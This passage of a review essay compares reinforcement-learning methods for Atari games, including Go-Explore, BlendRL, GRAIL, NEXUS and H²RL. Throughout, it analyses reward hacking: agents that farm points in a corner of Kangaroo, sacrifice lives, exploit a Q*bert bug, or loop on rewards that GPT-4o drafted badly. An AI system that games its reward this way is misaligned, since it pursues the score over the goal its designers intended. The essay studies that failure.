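Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue in *First return, then explore* that exploration bonuses leave two problems unsolved. They call the first detachment. Suppose an agent finds two promising corridors and explores the one on the left. By the time it finishes, it may have forgotten how to reach the one on the right, and its earlier visits have used up the bonus that led it there.

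The second problem, derailment, occurs when an agent's random moves stop it from getting back to a promising place. Suppose any random move on the fork game's 300-step route sends the agent back to the start. An agent that knows the route perfectly but makes 10% of its moves at random will complete it about once in 50 trillion attempts. With 1% random moves, it succeeds in 5% of attempts but hardly explores once it arrives.

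Go-Explore, their method, separates the two tasks:

1. It chooses a saved situation from an archive, favouring those it has explored least.
2. It returns there by restoring the game's saved state.
3. It takes 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one so that the player keeps moving in one direction.
4. It saves every new situation it encounters, together with the actions that led there.

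The program shrinks and simplifies each screen so that similar screens are grouped into one "cell". If it reaches a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, it replaces that cell's record in its archive. Because records are compared only within a cell, a newly discovered place stays in the archive even if going there loses points.

Saving progress makes a long, precise sequence much easier to find. Climbing the ladder takes twenty "up" presses in a row, and a program choosing evenly at random among 18 actions needs about 18 tries for each press. If each press reaches a new cell and the program always continues from the highest point reached, it needs about 360 tries for the whole ladder. A program that had to get all twenty presses right in a single attempt would need about $10^{25}$ tries.

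The search produces recordings of good games, but replaying the recorded actions fails as soon as anything in the game changes. A second phase therefore trains a PPO agent from the recordings. The agent starts near the end of a recorded game and practises until it matches the recorded score. It then starts a little earlier, and repeats this until it is playing from the beginning. During this phase, the game randomly repeats some of the agent's actions.

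| Agent | Random repeats in testing | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Pitfall* | *Private Eye* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation | Yes | 8,152 | −3 | 8,666 |
| NGU | No | 10,400 | 8,400 | 100,000 |
| Agent57 | No | 9,352 | 18,756 | 79,717 |
| Go-Explore | Yes | 43,791 | 6,954 | 95,756 |
| Human baseline | – | 4,753 | 6,464 | 69,571 |

Go-Explore scored much higher when Ecoffet and colleagues defined its cells by the player's room and position and, in *Montezuma's Revenge*, also by the level and the keys held. It then averaged 1,731,645 points in that game, above the human record of 1.2 million, and 102,571 in *Pitfall*.

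In *Kangaroo*, the search alone found playthroughs averaging 24,300 points, well above what agents earn in the corner. Ecoffet and colleagues did not train an agent from them, because other methods had already beaten the human baseline in *Kangaroo*. They also don't describe how the search earned the points. In the games with bonus loops, the search reached 63,149 points in *Krull*, about 60% of the human record, but only 3,668 in *Bank Heist*, less than 5% of the record.

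### Does Go-Explore depend on saved games?

A robot in the real world can't jump back to a saved state. Restoring states can also lead the search to a solution that works only by luck. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy road, where the safe route is a bridge some distance away. A search that saves its progress after every lucky step between the cars will eventually get across, and this shorter route then replaces the one over the bridge. There may be no policy that can repeat that crossing in new traffic.

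They reply in part that researchers already train most agents in simulators, which can save and restore their state. They also built a version that doesn't restore states. It trains a PPO agent to follow a recorded route from cell to cell, with a reward for each cell it reaches in order. If the agent gets stuck, its actions gradually become more random, so most exploration happens where it is needed. This agent has to make its way back each time, so a crossing that succeeded once by luck would be of little use to it.

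The version without saved states averaged 97,728 points in *Montezuma's Revenge* and 20,093 in *Pitfall*, in tests that randomly repeated actions. This is good evidence that returning before exploring helps even without saved states. But Ecoffet and colleagues tested this version only on those two games, with cells based on rooms and positions, so it is less clear how well it would do with cells based on simplified screens.

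The objection hardly applies to a language model that solves written problems, because a program can save an unfinished solution and continue from it repeatedly. In *POPE*, varying a model's wording did little for hard problems. Such variation is closer to an Atari agent's random single moves than to returning to a promising half-finished solution and exploring from there.

### Diversity Through Exclusion: making a familiar reward less attractive

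Instead of adding a bonus for new places, Sunehag and colleagues reduce the value of rewards that another policy already collects. Their agent contains several policies, and one of them plays each episode. If policy $i$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ and goes on to collect the return $R$, training reduces

$$\big(Q_i(s,a)-R\big)^2+\Big(\sum_{j\neq i}Q_j(s,a)\Big)^2$$

The first term moves the acting policy's estimate towards the return it received. The second pushes the other policies' estimates for the same actions towards zero. As a result, a policy values a reward roughly in proportion to its share of the visits. In the mushroom maze, a blue mushroom gives 25 points in total and a green one 18.75. A policy that makes a fifth of the visits to a blue mushroom would value it at about 5, so it would prefer a green one that no other policy visits.

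With this rule, two of the nine policies stayed with green, two with blue, and five found the more valuable red mushroom. The improved DQN that never switched to red had the same network and made the same share of random moves, so the rule explains the difference.

The rule also helped in Sunehag and colleagues' harder task, where agents earned a small, easy reward for holding one kind of molecule and a much larger one for keeping two chemical cycles running. Ordinary DQN never got beyond the small reward. An agent with the exclusion rule learned to run the cycles, whether it had two policies or nine. This comparison is less clear-cut, because the DQN agent had only one policy and the agent with the rule gave one of its policies five times as much practice as the others.

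The rule makes a trap less attractive but doesn't lead the agent to anything better. It might drive some policies out of the corner in *Kangaroo*, but they would still have to find the way up by chance, which even agents trained without monkeys never did. The method also assumes that rewards are never negative, so it would need changes for games such as *Tennis* and *Pitfall*.

### Resetting the network

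Nikishin and colleagues' periodic resets remedy primacy bias, not poor exploration. They can free an agent from a reward trap only if its replay memory already contains enough good experience to relearn from.

An ordinary PPO agent doesn't keep a replay memory, so resetting its whole network would restart training from scratch. That is unlikely to help in *Kangaroo*, where new PPO agents have repeatedly learned to punch monkeys.

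### Does a higher score mean more of the intended goal?

These methods explore differently, but all use the score to choose the final behaviour. Conti and colleagues keep the policy with the highest average score, and NGU plays with the policy that ignores the bonus. Go-Explore trains on its highest-scoring recordings, and Sunehag and colleagues suggest using whichever policy has recently earned the most. Wider exploration therefore leads to the intended goal only if the behaviour that achieves that goal also scores highest.

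That seems to hold fairly well in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent has to collect keys and open doors to get far. In many Atari games, exploring and surviving are also good ways to score. NGU beat the human baseline on average across five games with dense rewards, even when Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained it without the game's points. Success in such games is weak evidence about tasks where scoring points and reaching the goal require different behavior.

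In *Seaquest*, the score is a poor guide for comparing agents that are not yet skilled. Conti and colleagues' novelty-only agents came up for air in every run and scored 1,045 points. Ye and colleagues' PPO agents averaged 3,247, although they reportedly shot enemies until their oxygen ran out. Choosing between these agents by score would favour the ones that suffocated, even though a skilled agent that surfaces would outscore both.

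Go-Explore also learned behaviour that its designers had not intended. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the version without saved states sacrificed lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster, because losing a life cost no points. It often reached the treasure room on its last life, and a bug in the Atari software then kept it from reaching the next level. Ecoffet and colleagues solved this by ending each training game at the first death.

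In *Q\*bert*, Go-Explore's search found games worth 999,975 points, while the best learned agent that Ecoffet and colleagues list scored 26,172. Chrabaszcz and colleagues' agent had reached almost a million points by triggering a bug with apparently random jumps. Ecoffet and colleagues don't explain how their search earned its points, so it may have found the same bug or a very good way to play. The search is well suited to finding either, because it saves every new screen and continues from it with random actions.

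In *CoastRunners*, Go-Explore could save one recording of a boat finishing the race and another of a boat circling in the lagoon. It would train the agent on the lagoon recording, because that one has more points. But the race recording would still be in the archive, and a designer could train the agent on it by ranking the recordings by progress around the course instead of points.

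## Escaping by rewriting the reward or supplying a plan

A designer who knows what the agent should do can guide it more directly than an exploration bonus does. The designer can add a reward for the intended behaviour, or write rules for when to climb, surface or fight and train separate skills for those actions.

A permanent extra reward or rule can correct a specification failure because it changes what the agent tries to maximise or which actions it can choose. If the designer removes it and trains the agent on the game's points again, the new behaviour will last only if it earns more points than the old behaviour.

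### Rewards from the game manual

*Read and Reap the Rewards* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) used little human input beyond a game's manual. One language model searched the manual for answers to questions such as what happens when the player hits a ghost. A larger model used those answers to give a yes-or-no answer on whether a player who wants to win should hit the ghost. Each hit then added 5 to the agent's reward if the answer was yes and subtracted 5 if it was no. A simple program detected hits by measuring the distance between objects.

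In *Skiing*, where the player steers downhill between flags and avoids trees, the extra rewards improved an A2C agent's performance by 60%. The agent needed about a thousandth of the 80 billion frames that Agent57 used to solve the game.

Wu and colleagues also tested three games in which they withheld all points until the end.

| Game | A2C | A2C with manual | Agent57 | Agent57 with manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
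| *Tennis* | −23 | −5 | −23 | 0 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 452 | 580 | 708 | 1,000 |
| *Breakout* | 2 | 14 | 2 | 38 |

The scores were the same when the models read Wikipedia instead of the official manual. Withholding the points also removed any easy reward that could have trapped the agents, so the experiment tested sparse rewards. The score of 0 in *Tennis* is hard to interpret, because an agent that never serves gets the same score.

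The method could make the trap in *Kangaroo* worse. A language model would probably answer that a player should hit monkeys, since they stand between the kangaroo and her joey, and the agent would then get 5 extra points for every punch in the corner. A yes-or-no answer about a single object can't express that punching is useful only on the way to the top.

### SCoBots: a reward for progress

An expert can reward progress instead. With the object-based agents in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks*, which Delfosse and colleagues call SCoBots, the expert can attach a reward or penalty to any relation between objects, such as the distance between them:

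$$R_{\text{expert}} = \sum_{g} \alpha_g\, g$$

Here $g$ is the value of a relation, such as the distance to the joey, and $\alpha_g$ is the weight the expert gives it. The agent receives this reward in addition to the game's own points.

With this kind of guidance, the agents reached a level-completion score of 100% in *Kangaroo* after training for only 20 million frames. A suitable reward can therefore make the climb quick to learn.

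However, the formula doesn't protect against loops, because it rewards the agent for where it is, whereas potential-based shaping rewards the change since the last step. Suppose the kangaroo loses 0.01 points at each step for every pixel between her and her joey, and a rescue sends her back to a starting point 150 pixels away. If she waits 5 pixels from the joey for 100 steps, she loses 5 points. If she completes the rescue and spends those steps on another climb, she loses about 78. Unless the rescue earns more than about 73 points, the agent therefore scores higher by stopping just short of it. Delfosse and colleagues' agents did finish the level, so their reward evidently avoided this problem.

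Experts can also delete relations that mislead the agent. In *Pong*, Delfosse and colleagues found that ordinary agents followed the opponent's paddle, which tracks the ball, and missed the ball when the opponent became invisible. Deleting the distance to the opponent's paddle forced the agent to use the ball's position.

### BlendRL: rules for moving, a network for fighting

A reward still leaves the agent to discover the route. Shindo and colleagues instead gave their BlendRL agents rules for finding it, such as this one for *Kangaroo*:

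`0.73 up(X) :- on_ladder(Player, Ladder), same_floor(Player, Ladder)`

The rule is to go up if the player is on a ladder and on the same floor as that ladder. Each condition has a truth value between 0 and 1. If "same floor" is 0.9 and "on ladder" is 0.3, their product gives "up" a value of 0.27 before the rule's weight of 0.73 is applied. Training adjusts the weight, and a softmax turns the values for all actions into probabilities.

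A neural network that sees only the screen produces its own probabilities, and BlendRL mixes the two:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \beta\,\pi_{\text{neural}}(a\mid x) + (1-\beta)\,\pi_{\text{logic}}(a\mid z)$$

Here $x$ is the screen, $z$ is the list of objects, and $\beta$ is the network's share of control. Other rules raise $\beta$ when a monkey or a coconut is close and lower it when nothing is near.

Suppose the network gives "up" a probability of 5% and the rules give it 40%. With a monkey nearby and $\beta$ at 0.9, the agent goes up 8.5% of the time. Once the monkey is gone and $\beta$ falls to 0.1, it goes up 36.5% of the time. This mixture makes it harder for the agent to settle in a corner, because the rules move the kangaroo towards a ladder between fights. An entropy bonus on $\beta$ makes training less likely to switch off either the rules or the network.

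OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote the rules by translating a plan in the researchers' prompts into logic, rather than working one out from the aim of the game. The researchers told it, for example, that a player to the left of a ladder on the same floor should go right. With five example rules from another game, GPT-4o produced a correct set in all ten attempts for each game, but it never did so without examples. The researchers deliberately left out that the player can punch monkeys, shoot sharks and jump over barrels, so the network had to learn those skills.

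BlendRL averaged 12,619 points in *Kangaroo*, compared with 3,058 for NUDGE, an earlier system that used the same rules without the neural network. The paper lists PPO at 790, but this comparison may be unfair. BlendRL played a version with no falling coconuts, a repeating first level and random starting positions, while the PPO figure may come from games without those changes, since it matches the one in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks*.

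Later papers that tested BlendRL got very different scores.

| Paper | *Kangaroo* | *Seaquest* | *Donkey Kong* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BlendRL* | 12,619 | 4,204 | 3,541 |
| *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye and colleagues) | 1,482 | 117 | 85 |
| *Interpretable Meta-Policies*, by Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* | 1,956 | 2,139 | – |

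These results show that BlendRL's advantage depends heavily on the setup, but the original score could still be right because the game versions and training differed. Even 12,619 points is less than Ye and colleagues' PPO agents earned in the corner, so the score alone can't show that BlendRL escaped the trap.

### GRAIL: learning what "left of the ladder" means

A rule that uses "left of" needs a precise definition of the term, and the right definition depends on the game. In *Kangaroo*, the player counts as left of a ladder only if it is also on the ladder's floor. In *Skiing*, the agent has to judge its position relative to a flag while there is still time to steer.

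BlendRL relies on fixed definitions. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, replaced them with small neural networks that learn during play. Each network receives the horizontal and vertical offset between two objects and outputs a truth value. Reward alone might teach it to use "left" to mean "right", so a language model first writes a generic definition, and the agent pays a penalty for departing from it:

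$$L = L_{\text{BlendRL}} + c\left(1-\kappa\,\frac{t}{T}\right)L_{\text{concept}}$$

Training lowers the total $L$. The last term, $L_{\text{concept}}$, measures disagreement with the language model's definition. Its weight starts at $c$ and shrinks over the $T$ updates, at a rate set by $\kappa$. The agent can therefore start from the generic definition and adapt it to the game.

The first stage of training removed all enemies, used only the logic rules, and rewarded only major goals such as reaching the joey.

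| Source of the definitions | *Kangaroo* | *Seaquest* |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| GPT-4o, unadapted | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude, unadapted | 910 | 559 |
| Reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL, starting from GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL, starting from Claude | 3,625 | 981 |

In *Kangaroo*, adapting the definitions more than tripled the score and brought it close to the experts' result. GPT-4o's original definition of "left of the ladder" covered too narrow a band of heights, and Claude's stopped applying too close to the ladder. Adaptation helped less in other games. In *Seaquest*, reward alone worked almost as well, and in *Skiing*, GPT-4o's unadapted definitions scored slightly better than the adapted ones (−5,171 against −5,253).

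In the second stage, the researchers brought back the enemies and kept the learned definitions fixed. They also changed the reward to 20 points for completing a level and 1 for anything else, so completing a level was worth as much as twenty punches.

In both games, the agent with the highest return achieved the intended goal less often than another agent. In *Kangaroo*, GRAIL had the highest return, 8,155, but reached the joey only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 for BlendRL. In *Seaquest*, BlendRL had the highest return, 4,706, but never completed a rescue of six divers, while GRAIL completed about one per game.

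Emunds and colleagues nevertheless found that BlendRL retrieved an average of 15.8 divers in *Seaquest*. Both results could be right if BlendRL often surfaced for air with fewer than six divers on board. The submarine would then survive and keep shooting without completing a rescue, so the agent could reach a high score while missing the intended goal.

GRAIL also learned some distorted definitions. One network learned to treat the player as "on a ladder" mainly near the top platform, even when the ladder in question was lower down. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues suspect that the large reward for reaching the top caused this.

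### NEXUS: a separate reward for each skill

The network in BlendRL still learns from the game's points. In NEXUS, Emunds and colleagues gave each skill its own reward and value network. The *Seaquest* agent has skills for fighting, rescuing divers and surfacing. Points for sharks don't count towards the surfacing skill, so it can't learn from them to stay underwater.

Every skill learns from every step, whichever one is in control. If the fighting skill steers the submarine into a diver, the rescue skill learns from that too. A rarely used skill therefore has more to learn from than just its own turns.

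At every step, a set of rules decides which skill to use. In *Seaquest*, the rules work in this order:

1. If oxygen is low or the submarine is full of divers, surface.
2. If an enemy is close, fight.
3. If a diver is available, rescue it.
4. Otherwise, fight.

In a more flexible version, the rules only determine which skills are allowed, and a network trained on the game's points chooses among them. Another version has no rules, so the network can choose any skill.

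Emunds and colleagues measured progress towards the goals in the manuals separately from the score, counting divers in *Seaquest* and platforms in *Kangaroo*. The agents trained for 200 million frames on a reimplementation of the Atari games and received object positions directly. PQN is a relative of DQN that plays many games in parallel instead of using a replay memory.

| Agent | *Seaquest* score | Divers | *Kangaroo* score | Level completion |
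|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 550 | 33% |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 950 | 47% |
| NEXUS, no rules | 2,101 | 9.2 | 1,889 | 71% |
| NEXUS, fixed rules | 2,229 | 12.4 | 1,030 | 84% |
| NEXUS, rules and learned choice | 2,186 | 10.8 | 909 | 86% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 1,956 | 102% |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 1,522 | 110% |

Percentages above 100 presumably include progress on the next level.

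NEXUS got further than the ordinary agents in both games. In *Kangaroo*, the version without rules scored almost twice as much as the version with fixed rules but completed less of the level, so choosing by score would have meant picking the wrong version.

BlendRL and NUDGE got even further in *Kangaroo*. Emunds and colleagues attribute the older systems' strength to extensive hand-written detail. NUDGE's policy for *Seaquest* has 16 rules with 46 conditions, while the fixed NEXUS policy has four branches and four conditions.

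The comparison also doesn't show whether NEXUS can avoid a trap that yields a high score. PPO averaged only 550 points in this version of *Kangaroo*, far below the roughly 14,000 that corner-punching agents score elsewhere. PPO's low completion rate shows that it failed to climb, but not that it had learned to exploit the monkeys.

Another experiment supports keeping the rewards separate. Emunds and colleagues trained single PQN networks on the same skill rewards. They weighted the rewards equally, used weights chosen by a language model, or switched between rewards according to the rules. These agents learned individual skills, such as surfacing, but failed to coordinate them, and all performed well below NEXUS.

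Removing the enemies raised the fixed-rule agent's average in *Seaquest* from 12.4 divers to 41, but lowered its level completion in *Kangaroo* from 84% to 52%. In *Kangaroo*, its rules no longer made it fight, but its skill of moving upwards had been trained with monkeys present and evidently didn't transfer perfectly.

### H²RL: teaching the plan, then taking it away

Hybrid Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning (H²RL) uses rules only to prepare a network for ordinary training, whereas NEXUS needs its rules whenever it plays. Ye and colleagues' scores above 100,000 in *Kangaroo* and *Donkey Kong* came from H²RL.

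It starts with options, reusable skills such as climbing or jumping over a barrel. Experts chose the skills, wrote a reward for each and altered the games to make practice easier. In *Kangaroo*, the climbing skill earned 20 points for reaching certain positions, and after losing a life the kangaroo returned to the last platform she had stood on. For the fighting skill, the program moved her to a random place after each defeated monkey, so she could not practise only in one corner.

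A logic manager then selects an option from the list of objects. In *Donkey Kong*, it chooses climbing when nothing is near, the hammer when one is available on the level, and jumping when a barrel is close. A gate divides control between the manager and a new neural network. In *Kangaroo*, the gate favours the manager when nothing is around or time is short, and the network when something is near and there is plenty of time. The combined policy is

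$$\pi(a) = g\sum_o m(o\mid z)\,\pi_o(a\mid x) + (1-g)\,\pi_N(a\mid x)$$

where $m(o\mid z)$ is the manager's probability of choosing option $o$, $\pi_o$ is that option's policy, $\pi_N$ is the new network's policy, and $g$ is the manager's share of control.

PPO trains the network while the rules and skills help it play. This gives the network practice on the upper floors, which an ordinary PPO agent almost never reaches. Ye and colleagues then discard the manager, the options and the gate, and train the network on the game's points in the usual way.

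For DQN and C51, the manager and its options play games to fill the replay memory, and the agent learns from those recordings.

Ye and colleagues recorded how often each agent reached the higher floors in *Kangaroo*, over 30 games per agent.

| Agent | Second floor | Third floor | Top floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, DQN and C51 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rules and ready-made skills only | 100% | 30% | 30% |
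| PPO during pretraining, with rules and skills | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| DQN after pretraining | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C51 after pretraining | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The scores for PPO follow a different pattern.

| Agent | *Kangaroo* | *Donkey Kong* | *Seaquest* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 14,592 | 4,536 | 3,247 |
| Rules and ready-made skills only | 2,238 | 905 | 1,281 |
| Pretrained PPO, with rules and skills | 5,351 | 33,657 | 2,812 |
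| Pretrained network alone | 2,754 | 87,780 | 1,802 |
| The same network after ordinary training | 131,842 | 216,793 | 4,759 |

In *Kangaroo*, the pretrained PPO agent climbed more than ordinary PPO but scored far less, 5,351 points against 14,592. Selecting agents by score at that stage would have favored the ordinary PPO agent in the corner. Pretraining improved the score only after further training.

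The final *Kangaroo* score is also very consistent (standard deviation 1,221), which suggests that the agent repeats a reliable routine on the restarting level. It probably still climbs, but floor rates would be better evidence, and Ye and colleagues don't give them for this agent.

The *Donkey Kong* average is much less certain, because its standard deviation is more than half as large as the average. If that describes the spread between the 12 parallel environments Ye and colleagues averaged over, the standard error is about 36,000 points, so the average is only a rough estimate. The results also depended on the algorithm, with pretraining alone raising C51's score from 3,393 to 183,645 but DQN's only from 3,205 to 6,887.

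In *Seaquest*, pretraining lowered the scores of PPO (from 3,247 to 1,802), DQN (from 3,259 to 1,966) and C51 (from 4,381 to 2,774). The pretrained PPO network overtook its ordinary counterpart after further training, but the extra training may explain the improvement.

The rules published by Ye and colleagues contain a likely reason. When oxygen is low, the manager surfaces only if at least one diver is on board. The rule for fetching a diver applies only when oxygen is high. A submarine that is low on oxygen with no diver on board therefore has no rule that sends it to a diver or to the surface. The gate also favours the manager when oxygen is low, including in this case.

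H²RL agents also did well in versions of the games that allow continuous joystick movements. They averaged 84,665 points in *Kangaroo*, compared with PPO's 1,785, and 10,818 in *Donkey Kong*, compared with PPO's 3,836.

### Which part of H²RL matters?

Ye and colleagues removed parts of the system to test which were needed. The PPO agent with the list of objects but no pretraining stayed in the corner, so the ladders' locations alone are not enough to get it out.

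The agent with a neural network in place of the logic manager also got stuck there, and it scored only 418 points in *Donkey Kong*. A manager trained on the game's points can evidently fall into the same trap as an ordinary agent, even if it has a useful skill available.

The rules and skills also scored poorly on their own, so the neural network contributes a lot. Its final score was 59 times as high as theirs in *Kangaroo* and about 240 times as high in *Donkey Kong*.

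These comparisons leave out a simpler form of practice. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the dangers and started the kangaroo on random floors, PPO agents learned to reach the joey without any rules. Training such an agent on the normal game afterwards would show whether H²RL needs its logic manager or whether early experience of the upper floors is enough. Both agents should get the same total amount of training.

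### Does the designer supply the answer?

Experts rewarded H²RL's agent for climbing, made the practice safer and wrote rules for when to climb, so it is hardly surprising that the agent climbs. This makes H²RL weaker evidence of problem-solving than Go-Explore, whose search beat the corner-punching score in *Kangaroo* with no built-in knowledge that ladders matter.

Ye and colleagues compare their method to learning tennis, where beginners practise the grip and the swing before they play matches. They also point out that their manager is not an expert player and that they used no human demonstrations. The scores partly support their point, because the network became far better than the rules it learned from. But it learned to follow a route the designers had already identified. H²RL is most useful when people know roughly what good behaviour looks like but can't specify every movement.

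Language models reduce how much people have to write, but people still do much of the work. The BlendRL prompts described the route explicitly. GRAIL learns definitions, but it still needs a list of concepts and a set of rules, and its first training stage relies on a simplified game.

For NEXUS, GPT-4o generated skills, rewards and rules from the game manual. Emunds and colleagues then changed all of its rewards for *Kangaroo* and *Seaquest*, set distance and oxygen thresholds, and reordered priorities. For Crafter, a survival game, they wrote the skill rewards themselves. They acknowledge that the generated code needs checking and propose that future versions use recordings of play to correct it automatically.

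### Finding the objects

All these methods require the locations of the relevant objects, at least during part of training. In most of the experiments, the locations come from the game's memory or directly from the simulator, which avoids a difficult part of the problem.

Wu and colleagues built a complete system for *Skiing* that detected objects from the screen. It sometimes merged the skier with a nearby tree, so the agent didn't receive the penalty for hitting the tree, and it failed to detect some flags. For the other games, they read object positions from the games' memory.

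BlendRL is sensitive to such errors. Its performance fell significantly when Shindo and colleagues removed objects from the list with a probability between 10% and 50%. If the system misses a monkey, for example, it may leave the rules in control when the network should be controlling the fight.

Emunds and colleagues tested NEXUS with a 10% chance of missed detections and random errors in the positions. In *Seaquest*, performance dropped sharply when the errors appeared only in testing, but much less when the agents had also trained with them. In *Kangaroo*, all the agents improved when the errors appeared only in testing. Those that had also trained with errors either lost a little performance or improved, possibly because the errors had made them explore more. The researchers argue that detectors for Atari games are already very accurate, though detecting objects through a robot's camera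 would be harder.

H²RL has an advantage here because its final network takes only the screen as input. Detection errors could still disrupt its early training, but they can't affect it once the rules are removed.

### How far the evidence reaches

SCoBots, BlendRL, GRAIL, NEXUS and H²RL come from overlapping teams at the Technical University of Darmstadt, and Kristian Kersting co-wrote all five papers. They share software for finding objects and altering games, and they repeatedly use *Kangaroo*, *Seaquest* and *Donkey Kong*. An error in the shared tools, or an unusual feature of these games, could therefore affect several of the results.

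Wu and colleagues, who are outside this group, also found that written knowledge can help an agent, but they tested rewards from manuals, not logic rules or ready-made skills. The later tests of BlendRL are useful checks even though they come from related teams. The score in *Kangaroo* varies from 1,482 to 12,619, so results can depend heavily on the details.

SCoBots performed about as well as or better than ordinary PPO across nine Atari games. Emunds and colleagues tested NEXUS on *Pong*, *Breakout*, *Freeway* and Crafter. In the three Atari games it performed about as well as the baselines, which makes sense because those games don't require separate skills. In Crafter, it learned all five of its skills, while the ordinary agent concentrated on some of them.

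### When the written reward is wrong

GPT-4o's first draft for NEXUS shows how easily a new reward can create a new trap. Its climbing reward for *Kangaroo* gave 0.1 for every upward movement and didn't penalise moving down. An agent could earn a point by climbing ten steps up a ladder, then come back down and repeat the climb for another, much like Randløv and Alstrøm's circling bicycle. Emunds and colleagues replaced this with a reward based on the change in height, which penalises moving down.

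The draft for *Seaquest* wrongly calculated the number of divers on board as six minus the number with valid positions. If those positions refer to divers in the water, an empty sea would count as a full submarine, and the agent would earn the largest reward for surfacing with nobody on board, even though it would lose a life by doing so. The final version reads the number of divers directly and rewards refilling the oxygen.

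People can catch such errors by reading a few lines of code, which is an advantage over a reward hidden inside a neural network. But experts can still miss them, as the gap in Ye and colleagues' oxygen rules shows. Ye and colleagues warn that an agent may follow a flawed rule rigidly and that this may be hard to correct with later training.

Later training on the score can also undo a good rule. If Ye and colleagues' method taught a boat to finish the race in *CoastRunners*, the final stage would still reward it more for circling in the lagoon. The boat might keep racing if it never found the lagoon, but to make that behaviour reliable, a designer would have to keep a reward for finishing that was large enough to outweigh the reward from the targets.
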